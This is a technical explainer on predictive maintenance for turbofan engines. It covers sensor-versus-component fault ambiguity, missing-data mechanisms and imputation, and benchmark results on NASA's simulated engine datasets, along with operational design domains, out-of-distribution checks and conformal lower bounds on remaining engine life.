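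These comparisons can still fail because some real faults affect only one measurement. A faulty fuel nozzle, for instance, can heat one part of the exhaust and leave total fuel flow almost unchanged. A single temperature probe then reads high, just as it might if the probe were bad. In GE's nacelle case, the leaking pipe could easily have been mistaken for a sensor fault.

The worst case is a sensor error that cancels the fault. Suppose the illustrative engine's temperature sensor drifts downwards by 0.03 °C per flight, exactly offsetting the rise from engine wear. After 600 flights the margin has gone, but the screen still shows a margin of 18 °C. The residual stays constant, so no threshold will reveal the problem if the software uses EGT alone. Fuel flow would reveal it, as long as the software checks fuel flow separately and has not been adjusting its baseline during those flights.

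It is also unsafe to rely on fault messages to decide which unit is faulty. On Qantas 72, the two channels of each flight control computer sampled the false spikes at slightly different moments and calculated different results. The ATSB found that this timing difference was enough to produce fault messages for all three primary flight control computers, although they were working as designed. A model trained to link messages with repairs could have recommended replacing the computers, which would have left the faulty air data unit on the aircraft.

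A clean workshop test does not prove that a sensor was healthy in flight. The manufacturer of the Lufthansa sensors examined all three with the BFU present and found no damage, contamination or defect that would explain why two of them had stuck. An airline that treats such a result as proof that the sensor was fine will look for a component fault that does not exist, but if it blames the sensor for every strange reading, it will eventually miss a real component fault. When the data fits both a sensor fault and a component fault, the diagnosis should be "cause unknown", and somebody has to test the sensor and look inside the engine.

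## Estimating an aircraft's condition when readings are missing

When software rejects a bad reading, it leaves a gap in the data, just as a sensor dropout does. Many models cannot run with a missing input, so engineers often fill the gap with an estimate, a step called imputation. The method affects the quality of the estimate, but how much to trust it depends mainly on why the reading is missing.

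### Why a reading is missing

Statisticians sort missing data into three classes, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data* (2018), explains the classes with the example of a weighing scale that sometimes gives no reading.

Data are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if every reading has the same chance of going missing. For example, a congested radio link might lose one in twenty of an aircraft's snapshot reports, regardless of what the engine is doing. The other nineteen are still a fair sample, so the airline loses only some precision.

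Data are confusingly called *missing at random* (MAR) if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded information. Suppose an airline often fails to collect recordings at one hot, dusty airport. Engines wear fastest on flights from there, so an average over the remaining flights underestimates the rate of wear. But the airline knows which airport each flight used, so it can correct for the gaps by comparing flights from the same airport.

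Data are *missing not at random* (MNAR) if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself or on something else that nobody recorded. A scale, for example, might fail more often with heavy objects. In an engine, a hot gas leak might burn through a temperature probe's wiring, so the reading is lost because of the heat the probe should have measured. Data cleaning can also create such gaps. Suppose a fault produces EGT residuals of 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 °C on five flights, and a filter deletes everything above 20 °C as a sensor error. The remaining values average 14 °C, while the true average is 18 °C.

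A gap in the readings is dangerous when a fault causes it, because the missing readings are the ones that would have revealed the fault. The remaining readings look healthy, and engineers cannot tell from them why the others are missing. For example, a burnt wire and a failed transmitter can leave identical records. The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) warns that any inference from incomplete data relies on "subjective, untestable assumptions" about the missing values, and that people who fill in those values with simple methods are not always aware of the assumptions.

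Evidence about why a reading is missing has to come from elsewhere. If every parameter from an aircraft disappears at once, the likely cause is the data link or the recorder. If one probe stops sending data while nearby probes still work, a technician should inspect the probe, its wiring and anything close to them.

### A fault during a 40-flight gap

The example engine has 18 °C of EGT margin and loses 0.03 °C per flight, so it has 600 flights left before the margin runs out. Suppose its temperature readings stop for 40 flights, about a week for a busy short-haul aircraft, and a fault at the start of the gap raises the loss to 0.3 °C per flight.

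The crudest method is to carry the last value forward. This assumes that nothing changes during the gap, so the screen still shows 18 °C and 600 flights. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine advises medical researchers to avoid such simple fixes unless very little data is missing, because carrying values forward distorts averages even when the gaps are completely random. With engine wear, the error nearly always makes the engine look healthier than it is, because the margin shrinks with use.

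A better method extends the old trend through the gap. It allows for normal wear, but it assumes that the rate of wear has not changed:

> extended trend: 18 − 40 × 0.03 = 16.8 °C, and 16.8 ÷ 0.03 = 560 flights
>
> truth: 18 − 40 × 0.3 = 6 °C, and 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 flights

The forecast is 540 flights too high. On this aircraft, 560 flights take about three and a half months and 20 flights take four days. Most of the error comes from the rate of wear. If the system used the true margin of 6 °C with the old rate, it would still report 200 flights.

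The problem does not end when the readings return. The first new value is 10.8 °C below the prediction, and a rate check may discard it. A smoothing filter with a constant gain of 0.1 would accept it but lower its estimate only from 16.8 °C to about 15.7 °C. (A properly designed Kalman filter becomes less certain during a gap and therefore gives the first new reading more weight.)

The drop in margin across the gap gives the new rate sooner than the new readings alone. A loss of 12 °C in 40 flights is 0.3 °C per flight. If individual readings scatter by 4 °C, one new reading is enough to give this rate to within about ±0.1 °C per flight. A straight line through 20 new flights gives it only to within about ±0.15 °C per flight, and by then the margin will have run out. The calculation from the drop assumes that the fault began when the gap did. If it began later, the engine is wearing even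 faster.

Interpolation draws a line between the last reading before a gap and the first one after it, so it can repair a historical record but cannot estimate missing values until readings resume. It also assumes a smooth change. If the engine had lost 11 °C suddenly on the thirtieth flight, the interpolated record would show steady wear, and a model trained on that record would learn nothing about sudden damage. Developers who interpolate across gaps in test data can also accidentally overstate their models' accuracy, because the filled values contain information from later flights.

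### Estimating one sensor from the others

If only the temperature probe has failed, the rest of the engine's sensors still contain information about the engine. Regression makes use of it. Engineers take flights with complete data and fit a formula such as

> estimated EGT = *a* + *b* × fuel flow + *c* × core speed + …

They then apply the formula to flights with missing temperature readings. A calculation like this that runs continuously is called a virtual sensor. It can follow a change during the gap, as long as the change also affects the other sensors as it did in the training data.

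Faults can break that condition. A faulty fuel nozzle, for example, hardly changes total fuel flow, so the virtual sensor would report a normal temperature. The engine's controller can also mask wear in some sensor readings. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes how, in a widely used engine simulation, the controller holds fan speed steady in cruise by adjusting fuel flow. Wear in the low-pressure part of the engine then shows up in fuel flow and temperatures instead, which other faults also affect. This is the paper's interpretation of its results, which it did not test. If it is right, a virtual fan-speed sensor could be extremely accurate and still contain no information about that wear.

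In *Towards Trustworthy Data-Driven Gas Turbine Prognostics*, a paper for the 2024 congress of the International Council of the Aeronautical Sciences (ICAS), Apostolidis, Le Dantec and Stamoulis compared leaving gaps empty with two ways of filling them. They used engine data recorded in cruise by a retired fleet that flew between 2011 and 2018. K-nearest-neighbour imputation (KNN) replaces a missing value with the average from the most similar records. A generalized additive model (GAM) estimates the value using a flexible form of regression that adds up a separate curve for each input.

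In the first test, they randomly deleted half of one engine's EGT margin values from a complete period and tried to recover the overall trend. Filling the gaps with KNN was not significantly better than leaving them empty. When 70 percent of another engine's values were missing, the trends from the KNN-filled and unfilled data both nearly matched the true trend, while the GAM trend had a larger error.

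The ranking changed when the researchers needed individual values. They removed 20 percent of 2,909 temperature readings from the high-pressure compressor inlet, then estimated the missing ones from outside temperature and fan speed. The GAM estimates were close to the real readings. EGT predictions were slightly better with the completed data than with the gaps left in, and KNN did worse than the GAM. So a method good enough for a long-term trend may be a poor choice for finding a single abnormal flight.

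These are useful results from real engines, but the researchers deleted readings at random, so they tested only harmless gaps, which are unrelated to the engine's condition. The gaps in the original data were scattered over time, which rules out one long outage, but they could still have been related to the engine's condition. In the paper's example, the five measurements used to predict EGT nearly always went missing together, and a virtual sensor cannot work when all its inputs are missing. Apostolidis and colleagues also warn that filled values can make a dataset too uniform, "causing technical issues to go unnoticed".

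### How uncertainty should grow with the gap

All the methods so far produce one value for each missing reading, and later calculations treat that value as if a sensor had measured it. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling the gap several times:

1. Fit a model that predicts the missing readings and includes its own uncertainty.
2. Draw *m* different sets of plausible readings from it.
3. Calculate the engine's margin separately for each set.
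4. Average the *m* results and combine their variances.

The last step uses Rubin's rules, which van Buuren's *Why and when multiple imputation works* derives. The total variance is

> *T* = *U* + (1 + 1/*m*) × *B*.

Here *U* is the average variance within each completed dataset, which would exist even without a gap. *B* is the variance between the *m* results, which exists only because data is missing:

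> *B* = sum of (result − average result)<sup>2</sup> ÷ (*m* − 1).

The extra *B*/*m* accounts for using a finite number of draws, *m*. Van Buuren recommends a high *m*, such as 50, but five draws are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose the margin has a standard deviation of 1 °C before the gap, so *U* = 1. The engine's normal rate of wear is uncertain, so the software draws five possible rates of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 °C per flight. After 40 flights, the five margins are 17.6, 17.2, 16.8, 16.4 and 16.0 °C. Their average is 16.8 °C and *B* is 0.4, so *T* = 1 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 1.48.

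| Length of gap | Average margin | *B* | *T* | Standard deviation | Share of variance due to the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 flights | 17.7 °C | 0.025 | 1.03 | 1.0 °C | 3% |
| 40 flights | 16.8 °C | 0.4 | 1.48 | 1.2 °C | 32% |
| 160 flights | 13.2 °C | 6.4 | 8.68 | 2.9 °C | 88% |

*B* grows with the square of the gap's length, because an error in the rate adds up on every flight. According to van Buuren, once the gap accounts for more than half of the variance, the imputation model influences the result more than the analysis of the complete data would. In this example, that happens at about 58 flights, after which the margin on the screen depends mostly on an assumption about wear.

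This represents the uncertainty much better than a single number, but the estimate is still wrong for the engine with the hidden fault. The true margin of 6 °C is almost nine standard deviations below the estimate of 16.8 °C. None of the five draws included a fault, so the calculation accounted only for uncertainty about normal wear. *Missing data mechanism*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, shows the same limitation in a simulation. Multiple imputation came close to the truth when data were missing completely at random or when missingness depended on observed values, but not when missingness depended on unobserved values.

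The usual remedy is to vary the assumptions and report the range of results, as *MCAR, MAR, MNAR*, another version of that chapter, describes. For the engine, the obvious thing to vary is when the fault started, if there was one:

| Assumption about the 40-flight gap | Margin now | Flights left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 16.8 °C | 560 |
| Fault began on the last flight | 16.5 °C | 55 |
| Fault began halfway through | 11.4 °C | 38 |
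| Fault began on the first flight | 6.0 °C | 20 |

A fault that began on the last flight has hardly changed the margin, yet it cuts the forecast by 90 percent. Averaging the four rows would make little sense, because no engine is in the average condition. Two figures would be more useful to an engineer: 560 flights if wear has continued as before, and as few as 20 if this kind of fault has developed.

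The 0.3 °C per flight is an assumption. It cannot be estimated from the data before the gap, so it has to come from what engineers know about how quickly real faults progress. An airline can also use this figure to work out the longest gap it should tolerate. At 0.3 °C per flight, a margin of 18 °C lasts 60 flights, so a longer gap could hide the loss of the whole margin. A margin of 6 °C would last only 20 flights, so it makes sense to shorten the permitted gap as the engine wears.

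### Models that accept missing inputs

Some neural networks can use incomplete data without first estimating the missing readings. Along with the readings, they receive a mask, which has a 1 for each reading that is present and a 0 for each one that is missing. Without a mask, a network that receives zero for a missing temperature cannot distinguish it from a real reading of zero.

Zhuang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Constrained Mamba-SDE for Remaining Useful Life Prediction under Irregular Observations*, built a model of this kind for engines. One part of the network combines the readings and the mask into a summary of the engine's condition. During a gap, it repeats the last summary that it calculated from real data. A second part moves a health index forward in time. In simplified form:

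> change in health = effect of the data − base rate of wear + random variation

The model is trained to keep the effect of the data close to zero when readings are missing, so the health index falls at roughly the base rate. This stops the model from predicting, as less constrained models sometimes do, that an engine repairs itself during a gap. When readings return, they adjust the estimate up or down.

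The design assumes that a machine's condition "cannot change abruptly during signal loss". This is reasonable for slow wear, but wrong for an engine that sheds turbine material or develops a leak. For the illustrative engine, such a model would probably estimate close to 560 flights, for the same reason that the extended trend does.

In principle, a mask marking which readings are missing could help a network detect faults that cause gaps. If temperature probes in the training data often stopped reporting shortly before mechanics found a burnt exhaust part, the network could learn to treat such gaps as a warning. It would need many such cases, which few airlines would have. If an airline's newest aircraft had the least reliable data links, the network might also mistakenly learn to treat gaps as a sign of healthy engines.

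Another approach is to remove sensors at random during training, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) tested this on event detection, outside aviation, with eight input channels. It measured AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With four channels missing, this training raised the AUC from 0.741 to 0.982, and it did not measurably reduce performance when all the channels worked. With seven missing, the AUC rose only from 0.543 to 0.586.

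The method works while the remaining sensors still provide the necessary information. It teaches the network to use their readings better, but it can't replace what only the missing sensor measured. A further risk for maintenance is that a network trained to give an answer with half its inputs missing will give one that looks the same as an answer based on all of them, so staff need to see how many inputs it had.

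### Results on simulated engines

Most research on missing engine data uses two simulated datasets from NASA. C-MAPSS follows engines until they fail, with one snapshot of 21 sensors per flight. *Hybrid quantum recurrent neural network for remaining useful life prediction* (2025) explains that each simulated engine starts healthy with a little random wear, then deteriorates under a prescribed fault until it crosses a failure threshold, and that the simulation adds noise to the readings. The four C-MAPSS subsets range from FD001, the easiest, with one operating condition and one type of fault, to FD004, the hardest, with six conditions and two types of fault. The newer N-CMAPSS uses recorded flight profiles to simulate whole flights, including climb, cruise and descent.

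Researchers usually report the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, measured here in flights. With complete data, an ordinary recurrent network by Ürgen and Altınel (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance*, had an RMSE of 13.28 flights on FD001 and 15.71 on FD004.

Akbari Pour, Bijarchi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward accurate RUL and SoH estimation using reinforced graph-based physics-informed neural networks*, removed 3.33, 6.67 or 10 percent of the data from C-MAPSS. They deleted either single readings at random or whole sensors, then filled the gaps by interpolation, with the sensor's average from the training data, or with zeros. Filling with the average worked best, and the error stayed below 20 flights, compared with 10.8 to 12.4 on complete data. On the two subsets with a single operating condition, the error stayed close to that on complete data.

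Filling gaps with an average surprisingly beat interpolation, but the result may not carry over to an airline. The average comes from engines at every stage of wear, so it can make an engine close to failure look healthier than it is. If the missing sensor was the one showing the damage, filling with the average removes that evidence.

Zhuang and colleagues removed far more data, deleting 50, 70 or 90 percent of the readings, also at random. They also introduced short bursts of total loss and small timing errors. They compared their model with several others, including a recurrent network that received data whose gaps had already been filled using a Gaussian process, a statistical interpolation method.

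| Model | Data removed | Error on FD001 (flights) | Error on FD004 (flights) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ürgen and Altınel | None | 13.28 | 15.71 |
| Akbari Pour and colleagues | None | 10.77 | 12.38 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, model with mask | 50% | 16.68 | 17.11 |
| | 70% | 18.24 | 19.22 |
| | 90% | 19.43 | 22.18 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, gaps filled first | 50% | 24.13 | 27.18 |
| | 70% | 31.92 | 30.68 |
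| | 90% | 38.50 | 42.08 |

The gap between the two approaches widens as more data disappears, which is good evidence against filling in missing readings first when most of them are missing. *Rethinking Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Scarce Time Series Data* (2025) describes an older method that corrects each prediction using earlier ones. In a second comparison, under that paper's test conditions, the older method was more accurate than the new model when 90 percent of the data was missing from FD002, a subset with six operating conditions. Its error was 15.89 flights, compared with 18.18 for the new model.

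On N-CMAPSS, the new model's error was 7.37 flights with half of the readings missing and occasional short bursts of total loss. The error rose to 19.07 when the bursts were six times as frequent, but only to 8.39 when they were four times as long. More can happen during a longer gap, but in these simulations the engine keeps wearing along a smooth curve, as the model assumes.

The figures need caution for other reasons too. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) reports the settings that gave the lowest error on the test engines, and describes this as C-MAPSS practice. Choosing settings this way makes a model look more accurate than it would be on new engines. Results on N-CMAPSS are also hard to compare between papers. Cheng and Miao (2026), in *CruiseBench*, found that some researchers used every sample and others only one in a thousand,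 and that they chose different sensors and upper limits on remaining life.

That upper limit, or cap, has a large effect. Ürgen and Altınel, for example, label every engine with more than 125 flights left as having exactly 125. CruiseBench, which fixes one set of rules for the cruise phase, uses caps of 28 to 43 flights. Its best model has an average error of 3.46 flights, but it is answering a much narrower question. (CruiseBench also uses a "mask", but this one selects the cruise part of each flight and does not mark missing inputs.)

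An average error can also hide a dangerously large error on a single engine. Suppose a model is wrong by 10 flights on each of 99 engines, and on the hundredth it predicts the cap of 125 when only 20 flights remain. The RMSE rises from 10 to about 14.5, which is still a respectable result in the table above.

### What the simulations leave out

The most important case these tests omit is data lost because of a fault. C-MAPSS and N-CMAPSS supply complete records, and researchers then delete readings at random. Zhuang and colleagues use a more realistic test scheme than most, with noise that grows as the engine wears, but they also place the gaps at random. The results in the table therefore don't show how these models would perform if a fault disabled the sensor that could have revealed it.

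The simulated damage is also very regular. Cheng and Miao give the formula for abnormal wear in N-CMAPSS, leaving out its offset and noise:

> damage after *t* flights = exp(*a* × *t*<sup>*b*</sup>) − 1

The curve gets steeper, but it never jumps. The sudden losses of margin on some LEAP-1As do not fit it.

The simulated engines also never recover, because they run from healthy to failed without maintenance. In real data, Apostolidis and colleagues found an abrupt rise in one engine's EGT margin, which they attribute to an engine wash. If the wash happened during a gap in the readings, a model designed to prevent "self-healing" would underestimate the margin. That error is on the safe side, and the airline can avoid it by giving the software the maintenance record.

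Losing a sensor may also harm estimates less in the simulations than on a real aircraft. *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (2025) notes that many of the 28 sensors in N-CMAPSS are highly correlated, so the others can often substitute for a missing one. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) explains that researchers commonly keep only 14 of the 21 sensors in C-MAPSS because the readings from the other seven never change. Real sensors that share a connector or a computer can fail together, and deleting each sensor independently does not reproduce this.

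CruiseBench leaves out 420 of 7,473 flights (5.6 percent) because they have no cruise segment that meets its rules. That is sensible for comparing models under controlled conditions, but an airline has to monitor its engines on those flights too, including short ones where the aircraft never holds a steady altitude.

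## Recognising unusual conditions and withholding a prediction

A model trained on data from steady cruise will still produce a number for a short flight that never levelled off, and that number will look no different from a valid prediction. Engineers therefore have to define in advance the conditions in which the model's predictions are valid, and add checks that detect when an aircraft is outside them. When a check detects this, the system should abstain, which means giving no prediction and clearly showing that there is none.

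### Writing the operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the declared set of conditions and input ranges within which an AI component should work. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain that EASA applies the term to the machine-learning component and uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system. The ODD needs more detail than the operational domain because developers also use it to select training data and to check that the data is complete. EASA sets these objectives but leaves the method to developers.

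Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, sort the parameters into environmental ones, such as air temperature and dust, operational ones, such as altitude and speed, and system health, which includes any wear and sensor failures that the component has to handle. For a model that tracks EGT margin, the ODD might contain entries like these (the values are illustrative):

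| Part of the ODD | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Environment | Outside air from −30 to +45 °C; airports up to 8,000 feet |
| Operation | Full or reduced take-off thrust; flights with at least 10 minutes of steady cruise |
| Combinations | No take-offs above 35 °C from airports higher than 5,000 feet |
| Configuration | One engine type with the original turbine blades; at least 20 flights since the last workshop visit |
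| Required sensors | Valid EGT, fuel flow, core speed and outside temperature from the same take-off |
| Engine health | EGT margin between 5 and 90 °C; gradual wear only |

Sensor readings rarely show the engine's configuration, so the software has to take it from maintenance records. If a workshop installs redesigned turbine blades and the record arrives a month late, the sensor data can pass every check even though the model no longer matches the engine. The entry for required sensors should also state how long an estimated reading may replace a missing one, so that a virtual sensor can't satisfy the requirement indefinitely.

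Every input for a flight can be within its training range even though the combination is missing from the training data. Suppose the data includes take-offs at 40 °C only from coastal airports, and take-offs from 7,000 feet only in cool weather. A take-off at 40 °C from 7,000 feet passes both range checks, yet no flight in the data resembles it. Engineers cannot list all such cases by hand. Ten inputs with five bands each give almost ten million combinations, and 50,000 recorded flights can cover at most 0.5 percent of them. Many of the others are impossible. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of an aircraft at zero speed at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways.

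In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead derive the permitted combinations from recorded data. They tested their method on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with one region of the data left out. A convex hull wraps tightly around all the recorded points and fills in any hollows, so it wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of the points from the missing region. Their own method, based on distance to recorded points, wrongly accepted 4.2 percent, and only 0.55 percent once they had marked that region as forbidden. But an ODD built this way describes the conditions operators have recorded, so it will include any unsafe conditions in the records.

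The ODD can also omit a parameter that matters. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, an ODD for take-off lists only altitude and speed. On a warmer day than those in the training data, altitude and speed values well inside the domain can still lead to a wrong output. A monitor cannot detect this because it can only test the parameters included in the ODD. Errors in data processing are similarly hard to find if they produce a value within the permitted range. An outside temperature of 5 °C is 41 °F, and software that reads the 41 as degrees Celsius will accept it as the temperature on a hot day. Comparing the reading with an independent source, such as the airport's weather report, would expose the mistake.

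### Four checks on each new flight

Torens and Gupta, in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, describe monitoring the operational design domain (ODD) as a check that operating conditions match the training distribution. Written limits can detect only some mismatches, so engineers can combine them with other checks.

| Check | What it detects | How a wrong answer can pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
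| Domain limits | Values and combinations that the ODD excludes | The ODD omits the condition that changed |
| Distance from training data | Combinations unlike any past flight | A new fault produces familiar readings |
| Reconstruction error | Readings that do not fit together in the usual way | The network reproduces the unfamiliar readings well |
| Ensemble disagreement | Inputs for which several models give different answers | All the models make the same mistake |

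The distance check compares a new flight with each past one:

> distance = √[sum of ((new reading − past reading) ÷ typical spread)<sup>2</sup>]

With a typical spread of 10 °C in temperature and 2,000 feet in elevation, a past flight at 38 °C from 1,000 feet is √(0.2<sup>2</sup> + 3<sup>2</sup>), or about 3.0, away from the 40 °C take-off at 7,000 feet. A past flight at 22 °C from 7,000 feet is 1.8 away. If these are the closest past flights, and ordinary flights nearly always have a neighbour within 0.3, the software should flag the 40 °C take-off.

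Choosing the threshold is difficult. Christensen and colleagues set theirs so that about 10 percent of normal recorded conditions would fail the check. In tests on two collision-avoidance datasets, more than 99 percent of the points that passed were inside the known domain. But the check accepted only 59 percent of the valid points in one dataset and 46 percent in the other, mainly because the records did not include large parts of the domain. A new airline with few recorded flights would have the same problem and have to accept many abstentions at first.

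An autoencoder compresses a set of readings and then rebuilds it, and the reconstruction error measures the difference between the original and rebuilt readings. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, first remove the effects of operating conditions from simulated engine data, then train the network on the healthy part of each engine's life. A persistently high error triggers an alert. This works as a fault detector, but because damage raises the error as well as unusual conditions, software that discards every flight with a high error will also discard evidence of damage. When the error is high, the software should therefore withhold a "healthy" result and any estimate of remaining life, but still send the anomaly alert to the engineer.

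An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. If five networks predict 118, 119, 120, 121 and 122 remaining flights, they agree closely. If they predict 60, 95, 120, 150 and 175, the average is still 120, but the spread is too wide to rely on it. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable than disagreement is that it is unreliable, because the networks usually learn from the same data. If no engine in that data ever lost turbine material suddenly, all five may predict slow wear for an engine that has begun to lose material this way.

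Obvious departures from the training data are much easier to detect than small ones. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) tests ways to detect unfamiliar inputs in tools that design parts to meet a requested performance. For wings, disagreement among an ensemble of models identified requests for negative drag, which is impossible, with an AUC of 0.999. On gas turbine data, the unfamiliar points differed from the nearest training point by only 2 to 8 percent of each parameter's range, and the best check reached an AUC of just 0.75.

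*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) is the broadest recent test of how prediction intervals behave outside the training conditions. It covers 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including simulated data from aircraft engines and a ship's gas turbine. Each method gave an interval that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The intervals from an ensemble of five networks contained it 96 percent of the time in familiar conditions, but 60 percent of the time in the hardest new conditions. The networks' predictions differed more where their errors were larger, but not by enough to make the intervals wide enough.

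Models built from decision trees failed differently, because a tree gives the same answer for every input beyond its last dividing point. In one dataset, the models learned the heating needs of buildings with glazing of up to 25 percent, and then had to predict for 40 percent. One tree-based model predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre, its value for 25 percent, while the actual figure was 25.4. The intervals of the tree-based methods contained the true value in only 2 to 4 percent of cases. Similarly, a tree-based engine model trained only on engines that had lost up to 60 °C of margin would predict the same remaining life for an engine that had lost 90 °C as for one that had lost 60 °C. Many such trees would make similar predictions, so comparing them would give no warning.

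A wrong prediction can pass all four checks if the readings are familiar but now correspond to a different outcome. Suppose a new blade coating wears slowly at first and then fails quickly. An engine with that coating and only 50 flights left may produce the same temperatures, speeds and fuel flow as an older engine with 600 left. No test of the inputs alone can tell the two engines apart. Lawal and colleagues found a similar problem with a model for a roadside air-quality sensor, which they trained on data up to the end of November. Almost all the winter readings stayed within the earlier ranges, but one method's intervals contained the true value in only 69 to 74 percent of the hours from December to March. Validation on the months before December did not reveal the problem. For an engine, evidence of such a change has to come from inspections and from parts that workshops have taken apart.

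### Calibration and a lower bound on remaining life

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. If it gives each engine in a large group a 10 percent chance of a fault, about one in ten of them should be faulty. Calibration is different from accuracy. If 1 percent of a fleet is faulty, a model that assigns 1 percent to every engine is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which engine to inspect.

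Split conformal prediction is a way to turn almost any model's estimate into a bound with a known error rate. Engineers set aside some past engines that they did not use for training and whose actual remaining life they now know. For each one they calculate a score:

> *s* = predicted remaining flights − actual remaining flights

A positive score means that the prediction was too long. With 99 engines and a permitted error rate of 10 percent, the method works as follows:

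1. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
2. Take the score in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, and call it *q*.
3. Subtract *q* from each new prediction.

If *q* is 35 and the model predicts 120 flights for a new engine, the lower bound is 120 − 35 = 85 flights.

Including the new engine's score, there are 100 scores. If nothing distinguishes the new engine from the others, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions when they are ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than *q* and the engine lasts at least 85 flights. This reasoning holds even for a poor model, but a poor model has larger scores and so gives a lower bound. If *q* were 110, the bound would be only 10 flights.

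The 90 percent is an average over engines, so it may not hold for every type of fault. If 5 percent of engines have a rare, fast-growing fault, the bound can be wrong for all of them and still meet the target. The 90 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets of 99 engines. For any one set, the true success rate is typically within about three percentage points of 90. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter version with a separate allowance for an unlucky calibration set. If an airline recalculates the bound after every flight, the 10 percent chance of error applies to each calculation, so the chance of at least one wrong bound during an engine's life is higher.

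The number of engines limits how low the error rate can go. With 99 engines, the largest score gives a bound with a 1 percent error rate, and no finite bound exists for a lower rate. A target of 0.1 percent needs at least 999 engines with complete histories, which few airlines have.

Counting every flight as a separate example increases the number of examples but can make prediction intervals too narrow. Lawal and colleagues tested this on simulated engines by splitting each engine's flights between the training and calibration data. The model had already learned from other flights of the same engines, so its errors on the calibration flights were unrealistically small. One conformal method's intervals became about a quarter narrower than when whole engines were kept separate, but they contained the true value for only 90 percent of flights on new engines, down from 96 percent. In the worst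 band of remaining life, coverage fell from 90 to 78 percent.

The reliable version also had a drawback, because its intervals covered 66 percent of the full range on average. With remaining life capped at 125 flights, that is about 82 flights from end to end, which reflects the uncertainty but is not very helpful for planning.

### When past engines stop being a fair comparison

Conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the scores doesn't change their joint distribution. A person who saw the 100 scores without labels would have no reason to pick any one of them as the new engine's.

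A new route can violate this assumption. If dust makes engines on that route last 20 fewer flights than the model predicts from the same readings, every score rises by 20. The correct *q* is then 55, and the bound should be 65 flights, not 85. Repairs can also violate it, because a workshop can restore an engine's EGT margin without replacing every worn part. With a new engine type, even the link between temperature and wear may be different.

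The past engines may also be a biased sample. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* describes complete histories as scarce because operators remove most engines before they fail. If an airline let only its healthiest-looking engines keep running, the known lifetimes come from those engines, and their scores are weak evidence about the engines it removed early.

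Statisticians can correct for some changes by giving the past engines unequal weights. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes two versions, one that favours past cases similar to the new one and another that favours recent cases when conditions drift gradually. Suppose only 5 of the 99 engines flew hot routes, and each should count 25 times as much as any of the other 94. Their total weight is 5 × 25 + 94 = 219. The new engine, which also flies hot routes, adds 25. Its share is 25 ÷ 244, or 10.2 percent. That exceeds the permitted error of 10 percent, so the method cannot give a finite bound and has to abstain. The effective number of past engines is

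> (sum of weights)<sup>2</sup> ÷ sum of squared weights = 219<sup>2</sup> ÷ 3,219 ≈ 15.

This is sensible, since only five of the 99 engines flew hot routes, and five engines provide little evidence. But the weights correct only for a change in the mix of inputs. If the same readings now correspond to a different remaining life, as with the new blade coating, the corrected bound can still be wrong.

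### What happened when models moved to new conditions

In familiar conditions, the conformal methods that Lawal and colleagues tested gave intervals that contained the true value in at least 94.6 percent of cases on every dataset, against a target of 95 percent. In the hardest new conditions, the 11 methods that always gave an interval did so in 40 to 75 percent of cases on average. For the ship's gas turbine, the typical error grew 14-fold when models trained at speeds of up to 21 knots were tested at 24 to 27 knots. Tuning the models on the original conditions gave no useful indication of which would do well in the new ones.

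The 2025 review of domain adaptation includes a benchmark of prediction errors when a model moves from one simulated engine dataset to another. Domain adaptation retrains a model with sensor data from the new conditions, usually without known lifetimes, so that the network represents engines in similar health in similar ways. Over 12 moves between C-MAPSS subsets, the average error without adaptation was 36.41 flights. The best of eight methods reduced it to 21.90, a large improvement but still well above the 13 flights or so that an ordinary network can achieve when it is trained and tested on FD001, the easiest subset.

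The worst case was moving a model from FD003, which has two types of fault, to FD001, which has only one of them. Without adaptation, the error was 60.82 flights, even though the model had trained on the relevant fault. The benchmark also uses a score that penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. A prediction 100 flights too long adds about 22,000 points, while one 100 flights too short adds about 2,200. The average score was almost 36,000, so some predictions were almost certainly more than 100 flights too long. The best method reduced the average score to 21.

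Adaptation can also make predictions worse. In one transfer between N-CMAPSS datasets, the error without adaptation was 9.40 flights, and all eight methods raised it to between 9.94 and 12.20. Wang, Ragab and colleagues suggest that the datasets were already similar, or that the methods had matched noise. An airline would find it hard to know in advance whether adaptation will help, because measuring the error requires the engines' actual lifetimes, which are known only when the engines leave service.

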